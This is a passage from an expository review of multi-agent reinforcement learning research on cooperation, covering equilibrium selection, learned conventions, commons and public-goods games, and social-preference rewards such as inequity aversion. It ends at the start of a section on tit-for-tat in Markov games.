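3. These sequences fall into classes, such as peaceful and aggressive policies, and the classes form a reduced game that can have several stable outcomes.
4. Trial-and-error learning settles which of the stable outcomes a group reaches.
5. Some policies are harder to carry out than others, so difficulty affects the outcome as well as payoffs.

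The first two premises restate the 2017 case for treating cooperation as a property of whole policies, and they are hard to dispute.

The third premise is true of only some games. If the reduced game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, as it usually was in Gathering, it has a single equilibrium, so learners that came to cooperate would not have done so by selecting among equilibria. Learners can select among equilibria when the reduced game is a Stag Hunt or a Chicken, as it was in Wolfpack at some settings. They can also do so when policies respond to the co-player's behaviour, because the many equilibria of repeated games then become possible. Leibo mentions cooperation and equilibrium selection together, but evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

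The fourth premise follows if the payoffs allow several outcomes and learning is the only other factor. The fifth premise is why the small movements matter. If agents could carry out every policy equally well, a researcher could replace the video game with two buttons without losing anything.

### A Stag Hunt in which cooperation can fail

An invented example shows how difficulty can change the outcome. Agents from a large population meet in random pairs to play the earlier Stag Hunt, with its payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and a share x of them try to cooperate. A cooperator earns 4x on average and a defector earns 3x + (1 − x), or 1 + 2x, so cooperators earn more when x is above the familiar threshold of one half.

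Now suppose that hunting a stag takes skill, so that two cooperators succeed only with probability q and otherwise get 0. A cooperator's average falls to 4qx, while a defector's stays the same. Cooperating is better when

$$4qx > 1 + 2x, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad x > \frac{1}{4q-2}$$

| Chance that joint cooperation succeeds (q) | Average payoff when both cooperate | Share of cooperators above which cooperating pays |
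|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.625 |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.83 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1 |

At q = 0.75, two cooperators average 3, the same as a defector earns against a cooperator, so cooperating is no better than defecting even when everyone else cooperates. Somewhat below that value, the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. The players have the same options as before, but they are now too clumsy for cooperation to be an equilibrium.

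The example assumes that every pair has the same q, that defecting never fails, and that agents drift towards whatever currently earns more. Its numbers do not come from an experiment.

With perfect skill, neither equilibrium is risk-dominant. Any q below 1 makes mutual defection risk-dominant, so in this game even slight difficulty would break the tie in favour of defection in the long-run models of 1993. Difficulty in defecting can favour cooperation instead. If cooperating always works but defecting succeeds only with probability d, and a failed defector gets 0, the threshold becomes d/(4 − 2d), which is 0.41 at d = 0.9 and one third at d = 0.8. Gathering resembles this second case because an aggressive agent has to learn to aim.

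Skill also changes during training. If 70 per cent of the agents try to cooperate while q is still 0.8, they fall short of the 83 per cent needed, so cooperating earns less than defecting and fewer agents try it. If q reaches 0.9 while 70 per cent are still trying, only 62.5 per cent are needed and cooperation spreads. The outcome therefore depends on whether skill improves enough before too many agents stop trying to cooperate.

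This may have happened to the agents in a grid game studied by Yasir and colleagues. In one version, the estimated payoffs made hunting both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, yet agents trained from scratch collected plants. Those payoffs applied to skilled hunters, but the agents had to choose between hunting and collecting plants before they had learned to hunt well.

Small movements also change what counts as a mistake. In Young's model, a player who errs chooses the other strategy, whereas an exploring agent in a Markov game errs by taking a random step. One badly timed step can spoil a joint hunt, but two agents would need a series of lucky steps to complete one by accident. Random steps may therefore lead away from a difficult form of cooperation much more often than towards it, and a model with a single error rate for both strategies would not include this difference.

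### Conventions formed by habit

Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) ran the fullest experiment on equilibrium selection among agents that learn from pixels, reported in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*. They placed 24 independent learners in Allelopathic Harvest, a field of 685 berry plants, with 137 in each of five colours at the start of every episode. Agents eat ripe berries and can recolour unripe ones with a planting beam. The rate at which a berry ripens rises steeply with the number of plants that share its colour. An agent receives a reward of 2 for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. By default, the agents are divided into four groups of six, each with a different favourite colour, and no agent favours the fifth.

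Everyone could eat more if the field had a single colour, but the groups disagree about which colour. With two groups and two colours, this has the same structure as Leibo's third game, known as Bach or Stravinsky, in which two friends want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers.

Each agent sees a window of 11 by 11 squares and has twelve actions: movements, rotations, five planting beams and a beam that removes another agent for 200 steps. Planting red has a more obvious purpose than stepping left, but it changes only one plant in 685. To raise one colour from a fifth of the field to 58 per cent, the level at which planting stalled in the experiments, the agents must recolour about 260 plants, or eleven each if nobody undoes another's work. They have ample time, since an episode lasts 8,000 steps.

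Köster and colleagues proved that a field of one colour is an equilibrium under certain assumptions. Let F(m) be the ripening rate of a colour that covers a share m of the field, and suppose a lone dissenter can recolour at most a small share δ. The dissenter gains F(δ) from the preferred colour and loses F(1) − F(1 − δ) from the dominant one. If a preferred berry is worth t times as much as the others, dissent doesn't pay as long as

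$$t < \frac{F(1)-F(1-\delta)}{F(\delta)}$$

This limit is very high because F is steep. If the rate rose with the cube of the share, for example, a dissenter who could recolour 5 per cent of the field would need to value its favourite more than 1,100 times as highly as the common colour. In most of the experiments this ratio, t, was 2.

When the field was yellow from the start, the four groups of agents learned to leave it alone and ate as many berries as it allowed. Köster and colleagues also tried a population in which every agent preferred red. It started in a yellow field and made no strong attempt to turn it red, although every agent would have been better off in a red one. As in Leibo's second game, but on a larger scale, the group stayed in the worse equilibrium because of where it began.

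In a field of mixed colours, the agents first have to discover that a field of one colour is worth creating. They start with random networks and know neither the rules nor their own preferences, and no agent can create a one-coloured field alone to see what it yields. Köster and colleagues call this a problem of joint exploration, because a population can learn the value of some states only if many members happen to act in ways that lead to them.

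Agents also faced a start-up problem. Early on, an agent that plants may be wasting its effort because too few others support the same colour. Differing tastes were another obstacle. When four equal groups competed over a mixed field, agents replanted a lot, removed one another more often and ate fewer berries than agents who all had the same taste. When Köster and colleagues enlarged one group and shrank the others, support for the most common colour stayed very low until the growing group passed a critical size, and then rose quickly. A large group was necessary for a good harvest but did not guarantee one.

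The free-rider problem arises later. Even when all 24 agents preferred the same colour, they stopped planting once that colour covered about 58 per cent of the field. More planting would have benefited everyone, but each agent did better by eating while others planted. In matrix-game terms, this incentive to free-ride is greed, whereas the obstacle to starting the collective effort is fear.

Free-riding is a plausible explanation for the stall at 58 per cent, but the agents could also have trouble learning that more planting helps, because the benefit of one more red plant is small, comes late and is hard to tell apart from the effects of 23 other agents. A run in which every agent received the whole group's reward would test this. Planting should then continue past the same point if only free-riding held the agents back, but stop near it if they can't detect the benefit.

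To measure how far a convention has formed, Köster and colleagues compare the actual field with the one they would expect if every agent planted its favourite colour. In a long training run with groups of 11, 5, 4 and 4 agents, the expected shares are 46, 21, 17 and 17 per cent. The largest group preferred red. At first each group planted its own colour. Later the group that preferred blue began to plant red, and then the group that preferred yellow did too. Total planting fell as agents learned to overwrite one another less. Red came to dominate although fewer than half the agents preferred it.

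With four equal groups, Köster and colleagues made one colour brighter than the rest, and that colour spread during training. They compare this to Schelling's focal points, the options that people expect one another to choose because they stand out. The comparison is loose, since Schelling's players think about what others will notice, whereas these networks respond more strongly to bright pixels. The result shows that a feature with no effect on payoffs can select an equilibrium.

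### Where the argument could fail

Learners might not settle on an equilibrium at all. *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (Boutilier, 2013; originally 1996) gives a simple case. Two agents go left or right and are rewarded if they end up in the same place. Each action occasionally sends an agent the wrong way, and the agents see only where they land. If they start on opposite sides, each expects the other to stay there, so both switch and miss each other again. They keep switching until an action fails, and Boutilier found that agents with less reliable actions coordinated sooner. Failure, which undermined cooperation in the Stag Hunt example, helps here because it serves as exploration.

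The best reply is that most reinforcement learners explore constantly, so a fragile cycle of this kind shouldn't last. But noise also moves groups out of patterns they have reached, and Köster and colleagues saw populations occasionally shift from one convention to another. Their proof covers the one-coloured field, which the agents rarely reached, but not the partial conventions at 58 per cent. One could test whether such a convention is an equilibrium by freezing 23 of the agents and continuing to train the last one, and by separately training a newly initialised learner in its place. If either finds a policy that earns clearly more reward, the convention was not an equilibrium. If neither does, it may be one, although the learners may also have missed a better policy.

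The outcome could also depend more on the learning algorithm than on the game. Zhang, Zardini and colleagues (2024), in *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran two learning rules on the same two-stage Stag Hunt. Players receive 3.75 each if both hunt stag at both stages, but hunting hare is the safer equilibrium. Under log-linear learning, agents usually choose the action with the higher estimated value given what the other agent is doing, but sometimes choose a worse one, and they ended up hunting hare. Under the other rule, agents are either content or discontent. Content agents nearly always repeat their last action, discontent agents choose at random, and a high reward makes an agent more likely to become content. These agents ended up hunting stag. Both results held across 100 runs with different random seeds.

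This supports the premise that learning determines the outcome, but makes it harder to draw conclusions about the game from one algorithm. Zhang and colleagues' agents also observe each other's actions, which independent learners don't, and the guarantees apply only in the long run. Theorists have also shown that if the rate of mistakes can vary from state to state, suitable rates can select any stable state.

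The 2017 experiments of Leibo and colleagues support a modest claim about what one learning rule produces. Köster and colleagues report similar long-run dynamics from different randomly seeded starting networks, though large groups harvested well in some runs and not in others. Training several kinds of learner on several games, with many seeds for each combination, could settle how much the outcome depends on the algorithm. If games in which cooperation is easy to carry out produce more of it under every learning rule, then difficulty itself matters. If the ranking of games by cooperation changes with the rule, then the algorithm largely determines which equilibrium the agents reach.

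The objection that a matrix game's payoffs can account for difficulty applies here too, as when the Stag Hunt example replaced 4 with 4q. Leibo and colleagues maintain that adjusting the payoffs cannot account for differences in how hard policies are to learn. Stated that strongly, the claim seems wrong for any fixed level of skill. It is more convincing when skill changes as agents practise, because a single matrix contains a single q. With 70 per cent of agents cooperating, a matrix with q = 0.8 predicts collapse and one with q = 0.9 predicts success, but the actual outcome depends on how q changes during learning.

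A modeller could instead use a series of matrices, estimating the payoffs at several points during training. The modeller could then test whether a simple model of agents choosing between two options, given those payoffs, predicts the outcome of new training runs. If it does, the steps and turns matter only through their effect on the payoffs, and the simple model, which needs much less compute, would be enough. The hunters in Yasir and colleagues' work would be a good first case.

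The last objection is that people can reach a convention by thinking about it. In Schelling's best-known example, subjects had to meet someone in New York without agreeing on a place, and most chose Grand Central Station with no chance to practise. Countries also adopted the euro by planning. Köster and colleagues accept such cases and claim only that habit can be enough for some conventions, as in Hume's example of two rowers who find a common rhythm by trial and error. They admit that they don't know what share of real conventions arises this way. People might also deliberate at first and follow the result out of habit later, in which case we could infer little about a convention's origin from the fact that it looks habitual today.

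A change in circumstances can distinguish habit from deliberation. Someone who plans can respond as soon as they learn that the old choice has lost its value, but someone acting from habit needs to experience the loss repeatedly. Köster and colleagues ran a version of this test on their agents. They drew the 24 players of each episode at random from 12 networks, so the majority's favourite colour varied between episodes. Agents able to adapt within an episode could have agreed on a different colour each time, but these didn't learn to do so. To run the corresponding experiment with people, experimenters could let groups establish a colour in the same game, then change the players' favourite colours without warning and count how many episodes the groups need to switch. To find out how the convention first arose, they would have to make such changes from the earliest episodes, before anyone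 had formed a habit.

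## Shared resources, public goods and rewards that count other players

The agents in the berry field withheld work from the group when they left the planting to others, but a group can also suffer because its members take too much. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, use this distinction to classify dilemmas with many players. In a public goods dilemma, each player must give something up to provide a shared resource, such as a working irrigation channel. In a commons dilemma, each player can profit by depleting a shared resource, such as a fishery, so cooperating means holding back.

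Commons Harvest became the usual test of whether agents limit their use of a shared resource, and Clean Up became the usual test of whether they contribute to a public good. Researchers have since tested language models in similar games.

### The rules of the two games

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, introduced Commons Harvest. Twelve agents walk around a map and collect apples worth 1 each. The chance that an apple regrows at an empty site depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it:

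| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 steps |

An area that agents have stripped stays bare for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent from the game for 25 steps. A hit does not directly reward or penalize either agent.

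Suppose one apple is left in an area and ten empty sites lie within its range. Another apple will appear after about ten steps. An agent alone in the area should wait, since at a discount factor of 0.99 an apple ten steps away is still worth 0.9 of one eaten now, and the old apple will still be there. An agent with eleven rivals has to expect another agent to eat both. Perolat and colleagues tested a lone agent on a smaller map, and it learned to harvest sustainably and nearly optimally. So an agent trained with this algorithm can learn restraint when it receives the benefits itself.

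Hughes and colleagues describe Clean Up, a game in which five agents again eat apples worth 1 each, but the apples grow in a field fed by a separate body of water. Waste appears in the water with probability one half at each step. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and stop growing once it covers 40 per cent of the water. Every episode starts just past that point, so no agent can eat until at least one of them cleans the water. Cleaning earns no reward, and an agent has to leave the apples to do it.

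Hughes and colleagues also used a version of Harvest with five agents and slightly slower regrowth. In both of their games, the beam fines the target instead of removing it. A successful shot lowers the shooter's reward by 1 and the target's by 50.

### Reading a Schelling diagram

For groups of more than two players, a Schelling diagram takes the place of the table of four payoffs. It has two curves. One gives a player's payoff for cooperating and the other its payoff for defecting, both plotted against the number of other players who cooperate. An invented example with five players could look like this:

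| Other players who cooperate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff for cooperating | 0 | 40 | 60 | 75 | 85 |
| Payoff for defecting | 5 | 20 | 70 | 100 | 120 |

Fear appears at the left end, where nobody else cooperates and a player gets 5 by defecting but 0 by cooperating. Greed appears at the right end, where the four others cooperate and a player gets 120 by defecting but 85 by cooperating. Hughes and colleagues call a game with many players a sequential social dilemma if at least one of these temptations exists and each player does better when all cooperate (85 here) than when all defect (5) or when only that player cooperates (0).

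The diagram also shows the equilibria. In one, everyone defects, because a lone cooperator would get 0 instead of 5. In the other, exactly two players cooperate. Each of them gets 40 and would get only 20 by defecting, while each of the three free-riders gets 70 and would get only 60 by cooperating. The group then earns 290 in total, compared with 25 if all defect and 425 if all cooperate. The diagram does not show which two players will cooperate, which is a separate selection problem.

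To draw the curves for real games, Hughes and colleagues had to produce cooperators and defectors. In Harvest, they made cooperators by preventing some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. In Clean Up, they made defectors by removing some agents' ability to clean, and gave the rest a small share of the group's reward so that they would clean. The resulting curves showed that both games were dilemmas. However, the curves describe only these particular policies, and untried strategies might give different results, as with the two-by-two matrices of 2017.

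### Four measures of a group

The performance of an agent that plays alone can be measured by its reward. Perolat and colleagues proposed four measures for groups. Let N be the number of agents, T the length of an episode and Rᵢ the total reward of agent i.

- Efficiency is the group's total reward per time step, ΣRᵢ / T.
- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality:

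$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|R_i - R_j|}{2N\sum_i R_i}$$

- Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards.
- Peace is the average number of agents in play, meaning those that no beam has removed.

If one of two agents collects 30 apples and the other 10, equality is 0.75. It is 1 when all agents earn the same amount, however small, and 1/N when one of N agents collects everything. The formula is not meaningful when fines bring the total reward to zero or below. Sustainability is about 500 if agents collect apples steadily through an episode of 1,000 steps, and about 100 if they collect them all at a steady rate over the first 200 steps.

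### How a commons recovered without restraint

Perolat and colleagues trained independent Q-learners with small networks like those in Gathering, and the group passed through three phases. For about 900 episodes the agents mostly wandered and ate what they came across. They learned to head for dense areas and largely stopped firing because they found no benefit in it.

The agents then became so good at harvesting that, at the height of this second phase, they had destroyed the whole stock of apples by the middle of an episode. They collected fewer than half as many apples as they had when moving at random.

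From about episode 1,500 the harvest recovered. Apples were now so scarce that removing a rival left noticeably more for the shooter, and agents went on firing even as apples became more plentiful. Efficiency and sustainability climbed back to slightly above their original levels while peace steadily declined. Fewer agents were now harvesting at any one time. Each hit removes an agent for 25 steps, so keeping an average of six of the twelve agents out of play takes 240 hits per episode. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents learned far less sustainable policies, which is good evidence that exclusion caused the recovery.

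The Schelling diagram for firing and peaceful policies shows that, after 3,000 episodes, an agent earned more by firing, no matter what the others did. The only equilibrium was therefore for everyone to fire, even though the group as a whole did best when seven agents refrained.

Exclusion can also make restraint worthwhile. In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could fire. It drove the others out of a small territory, harvested there sustainably and earned more than they did, while the other eleven generally ruined the rest of the map. Inequality rose on maps where walls enclosed regions with a single entrance, because the first agent to learn to guard an entrance could take most of the apples for a long time. The others eventually caught up if the regions were equally fertile, but never did if one region was richer.

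People have found territorial solutions as well. Perolat and colleagues cite lobster fisheries and laboratory experiments by Marco Janssen and Elinor Ostrom, in which participants moved figures around a similar commons in real time and earned more money when they harvested more. Groups in these experiments often divided the resource into territories. People may have reached this outcome through a different process, since they can bargain, appeal to officials and reason about what others think, which these agents couldn't do. Perolat and colleagues conclude only that trial and error may sometimes be enough to produce such solutions.

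### Guilt and envy as terms in a reward

Another line of work gave agents a stake in one another's rewards. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed in 1999 that many people dislike inequality, and had written this dislike as a utility function. If player i receives rᵢ, its utility is

$$U_i = r_i - \alpha_i B_i - \beta_i A_i$$

Bᵢ is the total amount by which richer players are ahead of player i, divided by the number of other players. Aᵢ is the total amount by which player i is ahead of poorer players, divided by the same number. The α term therefore penalises a player for being behind others, and the β term for being ahead. Hughes and colleagues loosely call these terms envy and guilt.

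In a single round of the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1 and no punishment, a player who defects against a cooperator ends up 4 ahead, so guilt with β = 0.5 lowers the defector's payoff from 4 to 2. This removes greed, because cooperating with a cooperator still yields 3. Fear remains, because cooperating with a defector yields 0 and defecting yields 1. The game becomes a Stag Hunt, in which mutual cooperation is an equilibrium and cooperating is the better choice if the other player is more likely than not to cooperate. Adding envy with α = 1 makes that equilibrium harder to reach, because the exploited cooperator's payoff falls to −4 and cooperating is the better choice only if the other player is more than 83 per cent likely to cooperate.

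In a Markov game, agents seldom receive rewards at the same moment, so Hughes and colleagues compare running totals that fade:

$$e_i^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_i^{t-1} + r_i^t$$

Here γ is the discount factor and λ adjusts how fast old rewards fade. Every agent sees everyone's running total at every step. The strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Although β is small, the guilt penalty adds up because it applies at every step while the agent is ahead. Suppose totals fade by 5 per cent per step. An agent that eats one apple while the others eat nothing is ahead by 1, then 0.95, then 0.90, and so on, which adds up to 20. The total penalty is 20 × 0.05 = 1, the full value of the apple.

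In Clean Up, groups of five agents with a guilt term in their reward reached a high total reward, with two of the five regularly doing most of the cleaning. An envy term did not help. In Harvest, guilt helped a little when all five agents had it, and envy helped much more, even when only one agent had it. That agent fined the others for overharvesting, and the apples lasted. Agents with neither term failed in both games.

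Hughes and colleagues explain the difference by what agents learn from each term. In Clean Up, an agent that is ahead can reduce its guilt fastest by cleaning, because cleaning grows apples for others, whereas being fined does not make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, agents need to learn to leave some apples unpicked. Guilt is a noisy signal for this because who is ahead depends on a pattern of apples that changes quickly, but a fine arrives right after the offence.

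They also give a short derivation of why guilt needs company. Suppose that in the short run a cooperator earns c and a defector earns d, with d > c, and that x of N players cooperate. The average payoff is d − (d − c)x/N. If a defector loses g times its lead over that average, it is left with

$$d - g\,(d-c)\,\frac{x}{N}$$

This is less than c when x/N > 1/g. With g = 2, cooperation is the better short-term choice once more than half the group cooperates. With g below 1, it never is. Guilt therefore works where several agents happen to start cooperating early in learning. According to Hughes and colleagues, this happens in Clean Up but not in Harvest.

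Both remedies have drawbacks. The envious agents in Harvest destroyed much of the group's reward through fines, as people do in laboratory games with costly punishment. Agents with guilt are easy to exploit, so guilt works only if nearly all agents have it. To check the model, Hughes and colleagues built small games resembling the Dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum to give to another. Most human subjects give between 10 and 50 per cent. Only the agents with guilt behaved similarly, pressing a button that gave away their own apples.

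### A reward for influencing others

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for affecting what co-players do next, without reference to how well those co-players fare. At each step, the program works out how a co-player's action probabilities would have differed if the agent had acted otherwise. Agent k's influence reward at time t is

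$$c_t^k = \sum_{j\neq k} D_{KL}\big[\,p(a_t^j \mid a_t^k, s_t^j)\,\big\|\,p(a_t^j \mid s_t^j)\,\big]$$

The first distribution gives co-player j's action probabilities given the action agent k took. The second averages these probabilities over all the actions k could have taken. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions are. Suppose a co-player would go north or south with equal probability on average, but goes north with probability 0.9 after the move k made. The reward is then 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If k's move doesn't change the co-player's probabilities, the reward is zero. Agents learn from a weighted sum of this reward and the apples they collect.

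In Clean Up and Harvest, groups that included agents with the influence reward eventually collected significantly more reward than groups of ordinary learners. Letting agents see co-players' actions without giving them the influence reward also helped, but less. Jaques and colleagues ran five random seeds for each setting and compared the best setting for each kind of agent, so the curves show performance after tuning.

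One influential agent in Clean Up moved only when it was going after an apple and otherwise stood still, so when it moved, a neighbour could infer that there was an apple outside the neighbour's own view. This suggests why influence could help in both games, because a co-player free to ignore an agent will respond mainly to behaviour that carries useful information. But an agent can also influence others by threatening them or getting in their way, and Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence need not be cooperative. In a further experiment, they avoided this problem by rewarding influence only through messages, which a listener trained to collect apples for itself has no reason to heed unless they are useful.

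### How much of the pie others should get

Social value orientation, a concept from social psychology, describes how a person weighs their own outcome against other people's. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into an angle. If agent i earns rᵢ and the others earn r̄₋ᵢ on average, then

$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right), \qquad U_i = r_i - w\,\big|\theta_i^{\text{SVO}} - \theta\big|$$

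A target of 0° means that all the reward goes to the agent itself, 45° means that the agent earns as much as the others do on average, and 90° means that all the reward goes to the others. The weight w sets how much a deviation from the target reduces the agent's reward.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play. In some populations all agents had the same target, and in others the targets varied around a mean. The games were Clean Up and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples, where a patch never regrows once an agent eats its last apple. The table gives the mean total reward of a group after training, with the standard deviation in brackets.

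| Population | Mean target | HarvestPatch | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0° | 588 (102) | −10 (12) |
| Uniform | 45° | 666 (52) | 1 (2) |
| Uniform | 90° | 1,553 (248) | 564 (235) |
| Mixed | 15° | 553 (575) | 0 (6) |
| Mixed | 30° | 659 (107) | 2 (2) |
| Mixed | 45° | 764 (236) | 6 (7) |
| Mixed | 60° | 861 (122) | 319 (335) |
| Mixed | 75° | 1,168 (233) | 1,939 (561) |

Giving agents a preference for equal rewards barely improved results in Clean Up. The formula suggests a reason. The angle ignores the size of the rewards, so five agents with one apple each meet a 45° target as fully as five agents with a hundred each. Targets above 45° avoid this problem because the members of a group cannot all earn less than the others' average, so however the apples are divided, at least one agent still has a reason to produce more for the rest. Too much altruism may cause a different problem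 in Clean Up, because someone also has to want the apples. Uniform populations of altruists earned a high total reward, but a small proportion of agents received most of it.

McKee and colleagues read their experiments as support for diversity and report that agents from mixed populations learned more general policies. The rewards alone are weaker evidence. The figure of 1,939 comes from mixed populations with a mean of 75°, and the study had no uniform populations at 75° for comparison. At 45°, mixed populations earned slightly more than uniform ones, but the gap is small compared with the variation between runs. The researchers had also chosen w by trying values on uniform populations of altruists, which may have favoured high targets in general.

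### Whether a new reward solves the dilemma

A critic can object that all these methods avoid the original question, which was how selfish agents come to cooperate. An agent that loses reward when it gets ahead is no longer selfish. McKee and colleagues describe this change using interdependence theory, which distinguishes the "given matrix" of a game, its material payoffs, from the "effective matrix" that players act on once their preferences have transformed it. In those terms, the critic's complaint is that researchers replaced the effective matrix with an easier one.

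For agents with guilt this is partly true, but the replacement isn't trivial. As the Prisoner's Dilemma example showed, guilt can turn the game into a Stag Hunt, where a group can still end up in the bad equilibrium. Hughes and colleagues also found that the benefit of guilt in Clean Up, and of envy in Harvest, vanished when they delivered the penalty late. A late penalty still alters the payoffs, so if the altered payoffs alone were responsible, a moderate delay shouldn't matter so much. The better explanation is that inequality gives learners an early signal of damage that would affect their rewards only much later.

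Hughes and colleagues also chose their method because they wanted to know which individual inclinations produce cooperation in human groups. Training agents on the group's total reward would have assumed the altruism they hoped to explain. This is a fair defence of the research, but it doesn't explain where the inclinations come from, and the objection is strongest on that point. In a group of agents with guilt, an agent without it can eat while the others clean. Guilt is then itself a public good, and selection based on individual reward should gradually eliminate it. Hughes and colleagues leave open whether agents could evolve inequity aversion.

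### Fairness between unequal agents

Comparing rewards is a sound test of how agents behaved only if equal behavior earns equal rewards. *Fairness over Equality* illustrates the problem with two prisoners whose payoffs are years in jail. One has a prior conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If he betrays a loyal partner, he gets five years and the partner gets three, so comparing their sentences makes the betrayer look like the victim.

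The same thing happened in Harvest with ten agents, five of which received a reward of 0.5 per apple and five 1.5. Under inequity aversion, the low-reward agents were penalized so heavily for having less that they stopped moving, and the others ate all the apples. Under a preference for equal shares based on social value orientation, the low-reward agents aimed their beams at the high-reward agents, because removing them narrowed the gap in rewards.

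The proposed remedy is to compare each agent with its own record first. An agent's score, from 0 to 1, is where its running total now stands between its lowest and highest totals so far. If its total has ranged from 2 to 10 and is now 8, the score is 0.75. With this change, and with social terms weighted more heavily for agents that have more power over the game, both types of agent cooperated more and the targeted attacks stopped. One drawback is that an agent that has always done badly will count as fully satisfied when it does badly again.

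Another weakness of equality as a goal is that it ignores how much there is to share. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with agents that value expected future rewards through a function that rises with each agent's reward but falls with inequality. At one setting with equal weights, two rewards of 10 have a value of 10, while rewards of 19 and 1 have a value of only 1.9. Two rewards of 1 have a value of 1, so agents gain little from being equally poor. Wei and colleagues report higher total rewards and more equality than with inequity aversion in both Clean Up and Harvest, but their agents still need to know what others earn.

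### Caring about others without seeing their rewards

Requiring agents to see every other player's rewards is unrealistic outside a simulation. People can't see each other's enjoyment as a number, and companies whose machines share a road have no reason to publish their machines' rewards. *Fairness over Equality* relaxes this requirement by letting agents learn only how the co-players they can see are doing and pass their estimates on. The agents did about as well with this local information as with access to everyone's rewards.

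In *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026), agents judge each other's conduct instead of income. Each agent forms an opinion of those it sees acting well or badly, and exchanges opinions with agents nearby. An agent's reputation then affects its own reward. In Harvest, spreading reputations this way raised the rewards from apples and made behaviour more peaceful and sustainable. Wu and Silva still had to decide in advance which acts count as good, so the method is close to enforcing a norm.

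*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) goes furthest in removing agents' access to other players' rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from its observations and actions. It then uses this learned prediction to estimate what it would have earned in a co-player's place, and uses that estimate in an ordinary social preference.

In Clean Up with five agents, those that saw true rewards and were rewarded when others did well collected the most apples, 1,530, but the poorest agent got nothing and the two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning. Inequity-averse agents that relied on their own estimates collected about 12 per cent fewer apples, and each did roughly a fifth of the cleaning and ate roughly a fifth of the apples. These agents also estimated a co-player's prospects, so that an agent busy cleaning did not look poor just because it had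 not eaten yet.

In Commons Harvest, which was harder, agents that added estimates of others' gains to their learning updates collected twice as much as ordinary learners and ate their apples four times as late on average. Agents given others' true rewards collected still more, but nearly all of the extra went to one agent. Inequity aversion with true rewards failed badly, with a group total of −1,935, as agents fined one another or almost stopped harvesting. A single envious agent was enough to preserve the apples in the 2018 experiments, but envy seems to have a different effect when all seven agents in a group have it.

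The method still needs a lot of information. During training, each agent receives its co-players' observations and actions, which real strangers would be unlikely to share. In the main experiments, every agent also saw the whole map. When Mohamed and colleagues cut the view to 15 by 15 squares, simple benevolence still worked but inequity aversion failed, because its estimates of co-players' prospects now relied on a misleading part of the map.

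Estimating another agent's reward from one's own also assumes that the two have similar tastes. In one test, two of the five agents in Clean Up valued an apple at 2 instead of 1. Using estimates still led to a more even division than using true rewards, with a similar total. But the agents who valued apples more ate no more of them than the rest, whether the agents used estimates or could see the true rewards.

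## Reciprocity and influence on how others learn

Guilt, envy and altruism lead agents to cooperate by changing their rewards. An agent that cares only about its own reward can also have a reason to cooperate if its co-player's later behaviour depends on what the agent does now. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player using tit-for-tat gives the other player such a reason. From 2017, researchers looked for an equivalent strategy in Markov games, and for learning rules that would let agents find one on their own.

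This work involves three abilities that often occur together. An agent reciprocates if it responds to a co-player's behaviour in kind. It models the co-player if it predicts what the co-player will do. It engages in opponent shaping if it acts to influence how the co-player learns or adapts.

A reciprocating agent cooperates with a co-player that always cooperates. A selfish agent with an accurate model of that co-player defects, because it predicts that the co-player will keep cooperating anyway. A shaping agent also defects, because the co-player doesn't learn and so its learning can't be influenced. If the co-player learns from reward, however, a shaping agent may give up some reward now to make cooperation more rewarding for the learner. Tit-for-tat can have the same effect without any model, because a learner that faces it learns that cooperating brings more reward.

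### Tit-for-tat in Markov games

An agent can't usefully copy a co-player's last move when that move was a step to the left. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, therefore judge a co-player by the consequences of its actions. They define cooperative policies as those that maximise the two players' combined reward, and their method has four steps:

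1. Before meeting its co-player, the agent trains in self-play twice. Training with selfish rewards produces a defecting policy, and training with the sum of both players' rewards produces a cooperative one.
2. The agent starts the real game with the cooperative policy. When the co-player departs from the action this policy prescribes, the agent simulates the rest of the game many times, half with the actual action and half with the prescribed one. The difference in the co-player's average reward estimates what it gained by departing.
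3. The agent adds up these gains and keeps cooperating while the total is below a threshold.
4. Once the total passes the threshold, the agent works out by simulation how many steps of defection would cost the co-player more than α times its gains. It defects for that long, clears the account and cooperates again.

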